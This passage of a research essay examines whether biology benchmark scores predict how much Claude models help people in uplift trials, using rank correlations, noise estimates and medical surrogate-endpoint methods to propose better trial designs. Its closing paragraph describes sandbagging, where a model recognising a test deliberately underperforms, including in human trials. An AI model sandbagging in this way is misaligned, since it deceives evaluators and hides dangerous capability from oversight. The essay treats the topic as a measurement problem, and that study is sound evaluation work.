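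Opus 4.8 would have been a better test, because it came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower on VCT. Its release date would predict fewer critical failures than Mythos Preview's users made, and its VCT score would predict more. Anthropic also reports a VCT score of only 0.50 for Opus 4.7. It has not published a protocol trial of either Opus model, so the series of trials ends just before release date and VCT score would give different predictions.

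### Changing the measure of uplift

Critical failure figures cover only the assisted participants, so they don't measure uplift over the control group. The uplift ratio does, but for the last two models it depends on a control average that Anthropic shows only in a chart. If that average was 0.37 and Mythos Preview's users averaged 0.64, which are both possible values, the ratios would be about 1.41 for Opus 4.6 and 1.73 for Mythos Preview.

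With the published ratios for the other three models, the order is now Opus 4.5, Opus 4, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 3.7, which is the same order as on the first long-form task. That task's rank correlation rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and VCT's falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

Other reasonable ways to score the same trial give other answers:

| How the trial is scored | VCT or release date | Long-form task 1 | Long-form task 2 |
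|---|---|---|---|
| Critical failures | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Assisted score, with Opus 4.5 at 0.61 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Assisted score, with Opus 4.5 at 0.668 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Difference from control, if control was 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Uplift ratio, if control was 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Uplift ratio, if control was 0.32 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Uplift ratio, if control was 0.37 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

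Every row except the first assumes that Mythos Preview's users averaged 0.64. The difference and the ratios use Anthropic's originally published results for the first three models.

The last three rows differ only in the average score assumed for six people. The second long-form task predicts the trial perfectly if that average is 0.27, and the first does if it is 0.37. The lower figure is the one *Section 2* gives for one of the control groups, as read from the chart.

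In every row, at least one benchmark has a rank correlation of 0.9 or more. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore claim near-perfect prediction for either long-form task, or a strong relation for VCT, and could defend either choice of measure. The ratio corrects for the different time limits. Critical failures more directly measure whether a protocol would work, and their average doesn't depend on six people in a control group. So only choosing the measure before the trial can show that the researcher didn't pick the one that gave the best result.

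Anthropic registered two danger thresholds before the Opus 4.5 trial, but they don't establish which measure to use when judging whether a benchmark predicts the trial's results.

### How often luck would do as well

A rank correlation from five models is very imprecise. The usual way to get an approximate interval is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its errors are roughly even:

½ × ln((1 + 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 1.47

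On that scale the standard error is 1 ÷ √(5 − 3), or 0.71, so the 95% limits are 1.39 on either side of the estimate, at about 0.09 and 2.86. Converting them back gives an interval from 0.09 to 0.99 for VCT's correlation of 0.9, which is compatible with almost no relation and with an almost perfect one. The same method gives −0.68 to 0.96 for a rank correlation of 0.5. These intervals overlap so much that the trial can't show whether VCT or the first long-form task is the better predictor.

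The method is crude for five models and gives no interval for a perfect correlation of 1.0. But five models can be ranked in only 120 orders, so the chances can be calculated exactly. One order matches the trial ranking, and four others swap one pair of neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. An unrelated benchmark would therefore reach 0.9 or more one time in 24, and 0.5 or more 27 times in 120, or more than one time in five.

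One in 24 sounds fairly convincing, but it applies to one benchmark and one measure, both chosen in advance. Three benchmarks and three measures (critical failures, difference and ratio) give nine correlations. If all nine were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.9 by luck would be

1 − (23/24)⁹ ≈ 0.32

The measures come from the same trial and the benchmark scores from the same models, so the true chance is lower than 32% but well above one in 24.

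The acquisition trial is even easier to match by luck, since any one unrelated benchmark has a one-in-six chance of putting its three models in the right order. With six independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one will match is

1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. Finding a benchmark that put the three Claude models in the right order was therefore the likely outcome even if none of the benchmarks had anything to do with uplift.

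Anthropic published nine benchmark results for these models, counting the four parts of LAB-Bench separately, and five of them put the models in the same order as the regraded uplift ratios. If the nine benchmarks were independent, five or more would match by luck less than one time in 100.

But the benchmarks are not independent, because they all tested the same three models. If Opus 4 was the best of the three at biology and Sonnet 3.7 the worst, most of the benchmarks would rank the models in that order, so if one of them matched the trial, the others would too. The chance of five matches by luck would then be closer to one in six than to one in 100.

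### Noise from small groups

The difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 determines whether VCT or the second long-form task better matches the critical failures. If the two models' true order on critical failures were the reverse of the observed one, VCT's rank correlation would be 1.0 and the second task's would be 0.9.

Anthropic doesn't publish how much individual results varied, which we need to know to judge how firm that difference is. But it does report that Mythos Preview's 12 users averaged 4.3 critical failures, that the best protocol had two, and that all but two participants had at least four. Any set of 12 whole numbers fitting this description has a standard deviation between about 0.9 and 2.5.

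Assume that it was 2 for both Opus groups, which had ten people each. The standard error of the difference is then

2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.89

The observed difference of 1.0 critical failures is only slightly larger than its standard error. The 95% interval runs from 0.9 fewer failures among Opus 4.6's users to 2.9 more, so the trial does not establish which model's users did better.

VCT can't reliably order the two models either, because their scores differ by only 0.6 points. Anthropic later updated the software that runs VCT, which lowered Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful. The update moved the scores by three or four points, so a gap of 0.6 points is almost no evidence of which model is better.

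Across the whole series, noise in the critical failures matters less, because the averages range from 4.3 to 9.6. The variance of the five averages is about 4.4, and with a standard deviation of 2, noise would account for about 0.4 of that. A benchmark that tracked the true averages perfectly would then have an ordinary correlation of about 0.95 with the measured averages (√(1 − 0.4 ÷ 4.4)). More participants per group would raise that figure only slightly, so the number of models limits this measure more than the size of the groups does.

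The ratios are much noisier, because chance affects both the assisted group and the control group. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, as in one reading of the acquisition trial, and the two control groups of unknown size had ten people each, the standard errors of the five ratios would be between 0.23 and 0.31. The standard deviation of the ratios, with a control score of 0.37, is 0.28. Five models that gave the same uplift could easily have produced ratios this far apart. The first long-form task's perfect match with the ratios may therefore be due to chance, and VCT's 0.2 is not evidence against VCT.

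Small numbers also limit the expert testing that Anthropic uses alongside trials. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, objects that these evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. According to Anthropic, two of the chemistry experts rated the model 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third rated it 0, which lowers the average from 3 to 2.

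### Errors that push in one direction

More participants would reduce noise but would not remove biases in how Anthropic ran the trials and benchmarks. Some of these biases make benchmarks look like better predictors than they are, and others make them look worse.

The groups had different time limits, which biased the comparison in both directions. All the later groups had more time than Opus 4's, which exaggerates the improvement since Opus 4 and favours any benchmark whose scores rise over time. But Opus 4.5's users also had a day more than Opus 4.6's. If they did better only because of that extra day, VCT ranked the models correctly and its correlation of 0.9 is too low.

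The control groups may also have changed. Anthropic intends to measure uplift over what people could do with the tools available in 2023. But the control groups used the internet of 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic doesn't say in its descriptions of the trial whether they could see AI-written answers in search results. If they could, the later control groups had some help from AI. The ratios would then understate how much the newest models help, and VCT would look like a worse predictor of uplift than it is.

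Marking could bias the result in either direction. Anthropic changed the average score of Opus 4.5's users without explaining why. The change raises the rank correlation between VCT and the assisted scores from 0.7 to 0.9, but lowers the correlation for the first long-form task from 0.7 to 0.5.

Anthropic reports the benchmark score of each model's best snapshot. This raises every model's score, but it raises scores more for models with more snapshots. If the scores of a model's snapshots have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three will on average be about 1.7 points above the mean, and the best of ten about 3.1 points above it. That 1.4-point difference is more than twice the VCT gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If Anthropic tested more snapshots of newer models, VCT scores would rise over time even if ability didn't. If the number of snapshots varied at random, it would only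 add noise, which would weaken the correlation.

Saturation usually makes a benchmark look less predictive, because noise decides the order of models near the top. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that most public multiple-choice benchmarks of biological risk had saturated quickly, though VCT had not. The second long-form task's perfect record in the protocol trial may not last. Scores on it have fallen with each Mythos model since Mythos Preview, to 0.87 for Mythos 5.1. Biology experts who tried both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the later model equal or lower, which fits the scores. But Deloitte's testers had judged Mythos 5 more capable than Mythos Preview, although it scored lower. Without another protocol trial, nobody can tell whether the falling scores or the Deloitte testers' judgments better predict uplift.

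Finally, all five models come from Anthropic. Successive Claude models probably share much of their training data and methods, so they are not five independent tests. One change in training could improve both a model's answers to virology questions and the protocols it helps people write, so the two would rise together across Claude models. Another company's training might improve one and not the other. The correlation could therefore hold among Claude models even if benchmark scores don't predict whether a Claude model helps people more than a Chinese model does.

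### Adding the trials together

Several weak results can, in principle, add up to a strong one. For example, the probability that a benchmark would put three models in the right order in each of five unrelated trials by luck alone is 1 in 7,776.

The published trials allow a rough test of this reply. For every pair of models that went through the same trial, we can check whether the model with the higher benchmark score also had the better trial result. The protocol trial provides ten pairs, the acquisition trial provides three, and Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 provides one more for VCT. Anthropic's creative biology trial provides none, because Anthropic reports only that its two models did not differ significantly.

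| Predictor | Correct pairs, protocol trial scored by critical failures | Correct pairs, protocol trial scored by uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Long-form task 1 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Long-form task 2 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Release date | 11 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

The ratios in the last column are based on an assumed control score of 0.37. The count for release date leaves out the pair of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 because they came out together. Both columns use the regraded result for Sonnet 3.7. With the original result, VCT would gain a pair and each long-form task would lose one.

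The acquisition trial and the Beam comparison weaken the evidence that VCT predicts trial results, because each added a pair of models that VCT got wrong. An unrelated benchmark would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the critical failures in the protocol trial as well as VCT does. Over all three trials, it would have about a 1 in 15 chance of getting at least 11 of the 14 pairs right.

The second long-form task's 13 out of 13 is much harder to attribute to luck, which would produce it only one time in 720 if the two trials were independent. But when the protocol trial is scored by uplift ratio, that task's score drops to 10 out of 13 and the first long-form task scores 13. Combining the trials therefore does not solve the problem of choosing the measure after seeing the results.

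Weak evidence from several trials adds up only if their errors are unrelated, so that they tend to cancel out. These trials share a developer and a firm of graders, and two of the models appear in both Anthropic trials. Most importantly, the trials have not removed the effect of release date. In both Anthropic trials, newer models tend to score higher on benchmarks and help people more. More trials of the same kind would make that pattern more certain without showing that benchmark scores predict anything beyond what release date already predicts.

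The second long-form task predicts critical failures better than release dates do for only two pairs of models: Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The difference within the first pair isn't reliable on either the benchmark or the trial, while the difference within the second is clear on both. Random guessing would order both pairs correctly a quarter of the time, and the clear pair half the time.

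## How a benchmark could be validated as a stand-in for a trial

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial that waits to see whether patients live longer can take many years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or whether a tumour has shrunk. These quicker measurements are called surrogate endpoints. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Statisticians have argued for decades about what evidence justifies using a surrogate endpoint, and much of what they have learned applies to benchmarks.

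### A surrogate that failed

American regulators approved the drugs encainide and flecainide because they suppress extra heartbeats, and doctors hoped that suppressing these beats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a trial called CAST tested this by assigning 755 patients to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991), or 8.3% against 3.5%.

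The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, so the surrogate showed a benefit while the treatment was killing people. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* attributes deaths to dangerous heart rhythms that the drugs provoked. But the investigators' conclusion, reproduced in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, was that the mechanism remained unknown. Either way, the drugs affected survival in a way that counting extra beats did not measure.

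Similarly, a new AI model might answer more benchmark questions correctly but also state its remaining mistakes more persuasively, so that users waste more time on them. The benchmark score would reflect only the gain in accuracy.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a valid surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. He gave four criteria for checking this, and each has an equivalent for benchmarks:

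| In medicine | For benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | Models differ in benchmark score |
| The treatment changes the true outcome | Models differ in uplift |
| The surrogate is related to the true outcome | Scores are related to uplift |
| Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome | Among models with the same score, uplift does not differ |

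The central condition, in the last row, is that the surrogate must capture everything about the treatment that affects the outcome. Training compute did not meet this condition in the persuasion experiments, where two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute differed in how far they moved opinions.

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) explains why the criteria are hard to use. Failing to find a further effect of the treatment doesn't prove there is none, since a small trial would usually miss such an effect even if it existed. The criteria also require the treatment to have a clear effect on the true outcome, which is often missing when people want a surrogate. In two large ovarian cancer trials, for example, the effect on survival was not statistically significant. Uplift trials with ten people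 per group have both problems.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed measuring how well a surrogate predicts instead of declaring it valid or invalid. Their method needs many trials. Each trial supplies the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome, and a regression line through these pairs shows how well the first predicts the second. For benchmarks, each model takes the place of a trial:

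uplift of model *i* = *a* + *b* × (score of model *i*) + error of model *i*

Here *b* is the extra uplift that goes with one more benchmark point, *a* is the uplift the line gives for a score of zero, and the error is how far the model's uplift lies from the line. The quality of the prediction is the trial-level R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between each model's uplift and the average uplift)

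An R² of 1 means scores predict uplift perfectly, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average every time. In ovarian cancer, the time until the disease progressed predicted a treatment's effect on survival with an R² of about 0.94, and Buyse and colleagues accepted that time as a surrogate. In an eye disease, vision after six months predicted the treatment's effect on vision after a year with an R² of 0.69, and they considered that too low.

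They also measured whether the surrogate and the outcome go together in individual patients, which can give a different answer from comparing treatment effects. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes earlier trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but a treatment's effect on shrinkage was a very poor guide to its effect on survival. For decisions about which treatments to pay for, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* ranks evidence from comparing treatment effects above evidence from individual patients, and both above biological plausibility.

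*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) added a measure that is easier to base decisions on than R². The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the true outcome, allowing for the prediction's margin of error. In early colorectal cancer, a treatment had to reduce the risk of recurrence or death by at least 7% before researchers could predict that it would extend lives.

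An invented example shows what this would mean for models. Suppose researchers test 16 models whose benchmark scores average 40, with a standard deviation of 16, and whose uplift averages 14 marks, with a standard deviation of 8. If the correlation is 0.8, the fitted line is

uplift = −2 + 0.4 × score

For a new model that scores 50, the line predicts 18 marks of uplift, with a 95% prediction interval from about 7 to 29. The threshold is a score of about 33, because below that the interval includes zero. A correlation of 0.8 gives an R² of only 0.64, lower than the figure that Buyse and colleagues rejected for the eye disease. A developer could use a benchmark with this correlation to tell that a model probably gives some uplift, but not whether the uplift is modest or large.

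### What went wrong in the medical studies

Statisticians have found several ways this method can mislead. In advanced colorectal cancer, the correlation between treatment effects was 0.99 across ten trials, but it fell to 0.74 when Buyse and colleagues left out one small trial with unusually large benefits. The reduction in risk that a treatment needed to show rose from 14% to 23%. One very old model in a group of similar new ones could raise a benchmark's correlation in the same way.

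Too few trials can also make the method unusable. The ovarian cancer data came from only four trials, so Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues divided the two largest by hospital, which gave them 50 units to compare. Researchers can't do the same with AI models, because a model's benchmark score would be the same at every site that tested it. They could perhaps add snapshots of a model from different stages of training. This would be easy for a developer, but the snapshots would share most of their data and methods.

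Burzykowski notes in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* that each trial only estimates the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the final outcome, and that errors in these estimates distort the correlation between them. In medicine, the same patients usually supply both measurements, so an unlucky sample can push both in the same direction and create a false correlation. Benchmark scores don't depend on the trial's participants, so chance errors in the two results should be unrelated and will normally weaken the correlation rather than create a false one.

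Finally, a relation found with old treatments may not hold for new ones. Burzykowski calls applying it to a new kind of treatment a "leap of faith". Applying a regression fitted to chatbots would require the same leap if the next model could operate laboratory software or work unattended for days.

### Tracing failures in a trial's records

SecureBio proposes using a single trial to identify benchmark questions for testing later models. It calls this approach "correlates of uplift", after the term "correlate of protection" in vaccine research, which means an easily measured immune response that indicates how well a vaccine works. Researchers would search participants' conversations with the model for points where its advice caused a failure or helped someone succeed. They would then match each point to an existing benchmark question that tests the same ability, or write a new one. When a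 new model was released, researchers could use these questions to check whether it still made the mistakes that had held participants back.

The analysis of the cloning task in Active Site's laboratory trial is an early version of this. It found several mistakes that newer models no longer made.

The method has to assume how a participant would have acted on a better answer. A reader commenting on SecureBio's article objected that researchers must guess whether a newer model would have answered more helpfully and whether that would have changed the participant's chance of success. Suppose that bad advice stopped 40 people and that a new model gives good advice in 30 of those cases. There would be 30 more successes if all 30 people had followed the advice and succeeded, but about seven more if 60% had followed it and 40% of those had completed the remaining work.

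Instead of guessing, researchers could start new participants at the point where earlier ones went wrong, give half of them the old model's answer and half the new model's, and count how many in each group recover. This experiment would be much shorter than repeating the trial. It would miss some differences, because someone with a better model from the start would have asked different questions and might never have reached that point.

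Researchers might also choose benchmark questions that only fit one group's chance failures. To avoid this, they could choose the questions using half of the participants' records and check them against the other half. Even then, the check would show only that better answers go with success for individual participants. The tumour shrinkage trials show that such a link may not predict which treatment, or model, helps more overall.

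### Fixed criteria and proxy tasks

Other proposals aim to make trial results clear enough to compare with other measures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, from researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, sets out in advance who counts as a non-expert, which threats a study covers and how much improvement counts as "material uplift". The researchers applied the framework to a pre-release model in a trial with 527 participants, who wrote plans in four areas. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

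| Area | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

Experts rated the model's instruction about equally good in the chemical and radiological areas, but only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. In this trial, then, ratings of the model's contribution did not distinguish the area with confirmed uplift from one without it. These ratings are not an automated benchmark, and the framework does not connect benchmark scores to uplift.

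The test for material uplift was strict, so a "no" does not mean people gained nothing. The model had to help by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting a plan and for people revising one, and both gains had to remain significant after a correction for testing many measures. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more lenient corrections in this field because strict ones can hide real risks. A regression also needs the size of each model's uplift, even when it is small, rather than only a yes or no.

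After the trial, Amazon changed the model's training and content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests. The model might have scored the same on a benchmark of its underlying knowledge before and after those changes. Any relation between scores and uplift therefore applies only to models with comparable safeguards.

Vaccaro and colleagues also consider whether results on the harmless task in a trial apply to the harmful task it represents. They suggest describing each task by features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. However, their standard is low. They set it at an R² above 0.25 in the main text, but at a correlation of at least 0.25 in the appendix, which is an R² of only about 0.06.

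The gap between a benchmark and a trial compounds the gap between the trial and real misuse. Suppose a benchmark's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with uplift in the trial, and uplift in the trial has a correlation of 0.5 with uplift in real misuse. If the scores carry no other information about real misuse, their correlation with uplift in real misuse would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Validating a benchmark against a trial can't make it a better guide to real misuse than the trial is.

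### A trial that could estimate the relation

The most direct approach would be to test many models in one trial. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one model or to a shared control group. Everyone would do the same harmless task in the same weeks, with the same time limit. One team would grade all the work by one rubric, without knowing who had used which model. The task should be hard enough that the control group struggles but easy enough that many people make progress. Participants should use the same version of each model that was tested on the benchmark.

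Before the trial, researchers would publish which benchmark and measure of uplift they would use, so that they couldn't pick the pair that matched best afterwards. They could test other benchmarks too, but only the one they had named would count as a fair test.

The trial should include old, weak models to widen the range of scores. If the scores in the invented example were only a third as spread out, but the slope and the scatter around the line stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.8 to about 0.4. Researchers would then need about 24 models instead of 7 to show that it was above zero. The scores should be spread evenly, so that no single model decides the result. The models should also come from several developers and include small recent ones and large older ones. Otherwise, release date might predict uplift just as well as the benchmark.

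Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study also have the model do the task alone. This would help explain why a benchmark failed to predict uplift. If benchmark scores don't predict how well models do the task alone, the benchmark is testing the wrong thing. If the scores do predict this, but people with better models gain no more than people with worse ones, the problem lies in how people use the models, and a harder benchmark won't fix it.

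### How many models it would take

The number of models depends on what researchers want to rule out. On the scale used earlier for the interval around a correlation, 0.8 becomes 1.10 and 0.5 becomes 0.55, and the standard error is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3) for *n* models. To exclude zero, the margin of error must be smaller than 1.10:

*n* > 3 + (1.96 ÷ 1.10)² ≈ 6.2

so the trial needs 7 models. To exclude 0.5, the margin must be smaller than the distance from 1.10 to 0.55:

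*n* > 3 + (1.96 ÷ 0.55)² ≈ 15.7

so it needs 16. But these figures assume that the trial happens to measure a correlation of exactly 0.8. If 0.8 is the true value, the measured one will be lower about half the time, and the trial will then miss its target. A better chance of success takes more models:

| If the true correlation is 0.8 | Models to exclude zero | Models to exclude 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
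| About a 50% chance of success | 7 | 16 |
| 80% chance | 10 | about 29 |
| 95% chance | 14 | about 46 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift trials have a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect. Few research groups could meet that standard for a correlation of 0.5, but ruling out a correlation of zero is feasible.

These calculations also treat each model's uplift as known exactly. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 marks and the models' true uplifts have a standard deviation of 8, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to a measured one of about 0.69 with ten people per model, or about 0.77 with 40.

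Researchers can correct for this noise if they know how large it is, but the corrected correlation is less precise. To have the table's 50% chance of excluding a true correlation of 0.5, they would need about 29 models with ten people each (290 people) or 19 models with 40 people each (760 people). Testing more models with fewer people per model therefore takes fewer people in total. A developer who wants to measure one model's uplift precisely should instead test more people on that model.

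Chance variation in the shared control group's results would change only *a*, not *b* or the correlation. The group should still be large, because an error in *a* would carry over into every later forecast.

### What it would cost

A compromise might be to test 23 models with 20 people each, plus a control group of 100, for a total of 560 people. If each person worked for eight hours at the $28 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid, wages would come to about $125,000. Having two experts each spend an hour grading every piece of work, at an assumed $150 an hour, would add $168,000, and recruitment and staff would add more. If the participants were instead biologists with doctorates, working for 16 hours each at perhaps $100 an hour, their wages would come to about $900,000.

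A trial of written work seems worth that price, though it is high for one study. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and developers already use benchmarks to make decisions without knowing how well they predict uplift. A laboratory version would be much harder to justify. With groups as large as Active Site's, testing 23 models would require about 1,850 people, twelve times as many as took part in its trial. Researchers could instead use the written trial to find the most promising benchmark, then test one weak model and one strong one in the laboratory.

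Developers could also spread the cost over several years. If they agreed on one task and rubric, each trial of a new model would add a point to the regression. Every round would need a new control group and at least one model from an earlier round, to show whether the participants or the grading had changed. SecureBio expects benchmarks to saturate after only a few generations of models, but argues that researchers can link an old benchmark to its successor by running both on the same models.

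### Ruling out danger with a low score

A benchmark can be useful before anyone has validated it over its whole range. A model that lacks the knowledge a task requires is unlikely to help people much with it, so SecureBio sees low scores as evidence for ruling out a risk. In the invented example, the upper end of the prediction interval stays below 20 marks for any model that scores 26 or less. A developer who considered 20 marks dangerous could reasonably skip the trial for such a model.

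Evidence for a cut-off like this accumulates slowly. If researchers tested five models that scored below it and none gave dangerous uplift, up to 45% of such models could still do so. With ten models, the limit would be 26%. These figures use only how many models gave dangerous uplift. A regression can support a cut-off with fewer trials, but only if the relation between score and uplift is a straight line at low scores.

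Low scores are also becoming less relevant to the most capable models, which already beat experts on several biology benchmarks. The approach is more useful for small models and for models weaker than one the developer has already tested, as in Anthropic's decision about Opus 4.8. Another reader of SecureBio's article suggests the reverse, that once one model has shown uplift, a more capable successor presumably gives it too, so developers could spend their money on testing safeguards. That assumption is a sensible precaution, although the professionals in Merali's study gained no more from the strongest models than from weaker ones.

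A low score is reassuring only if the testers measured the model's full ability. If extra training raised a model's score from 26 to 41, the upper end of its predicted uplift in the example would rise from just under 20 marks to about 25. This is a particular concern with open-weight models. Testers should therefore score the strongest version an attacker could realistically build.

A model that recognises a test may also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio notes that no one has conclusively solved this problem, and that a company could suppress its model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability continued to grow. A regression fitted to scores that were not deliberately lowered would then predict too little uplift, and the benchmark result would not reveal the error. Human trials of a few randomly chosen low-scoring models could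 reveal it by showing that a model helped people far more than its score predicted. The trials would miss the error if the model also recognised them as tests and gave users less help than it could.
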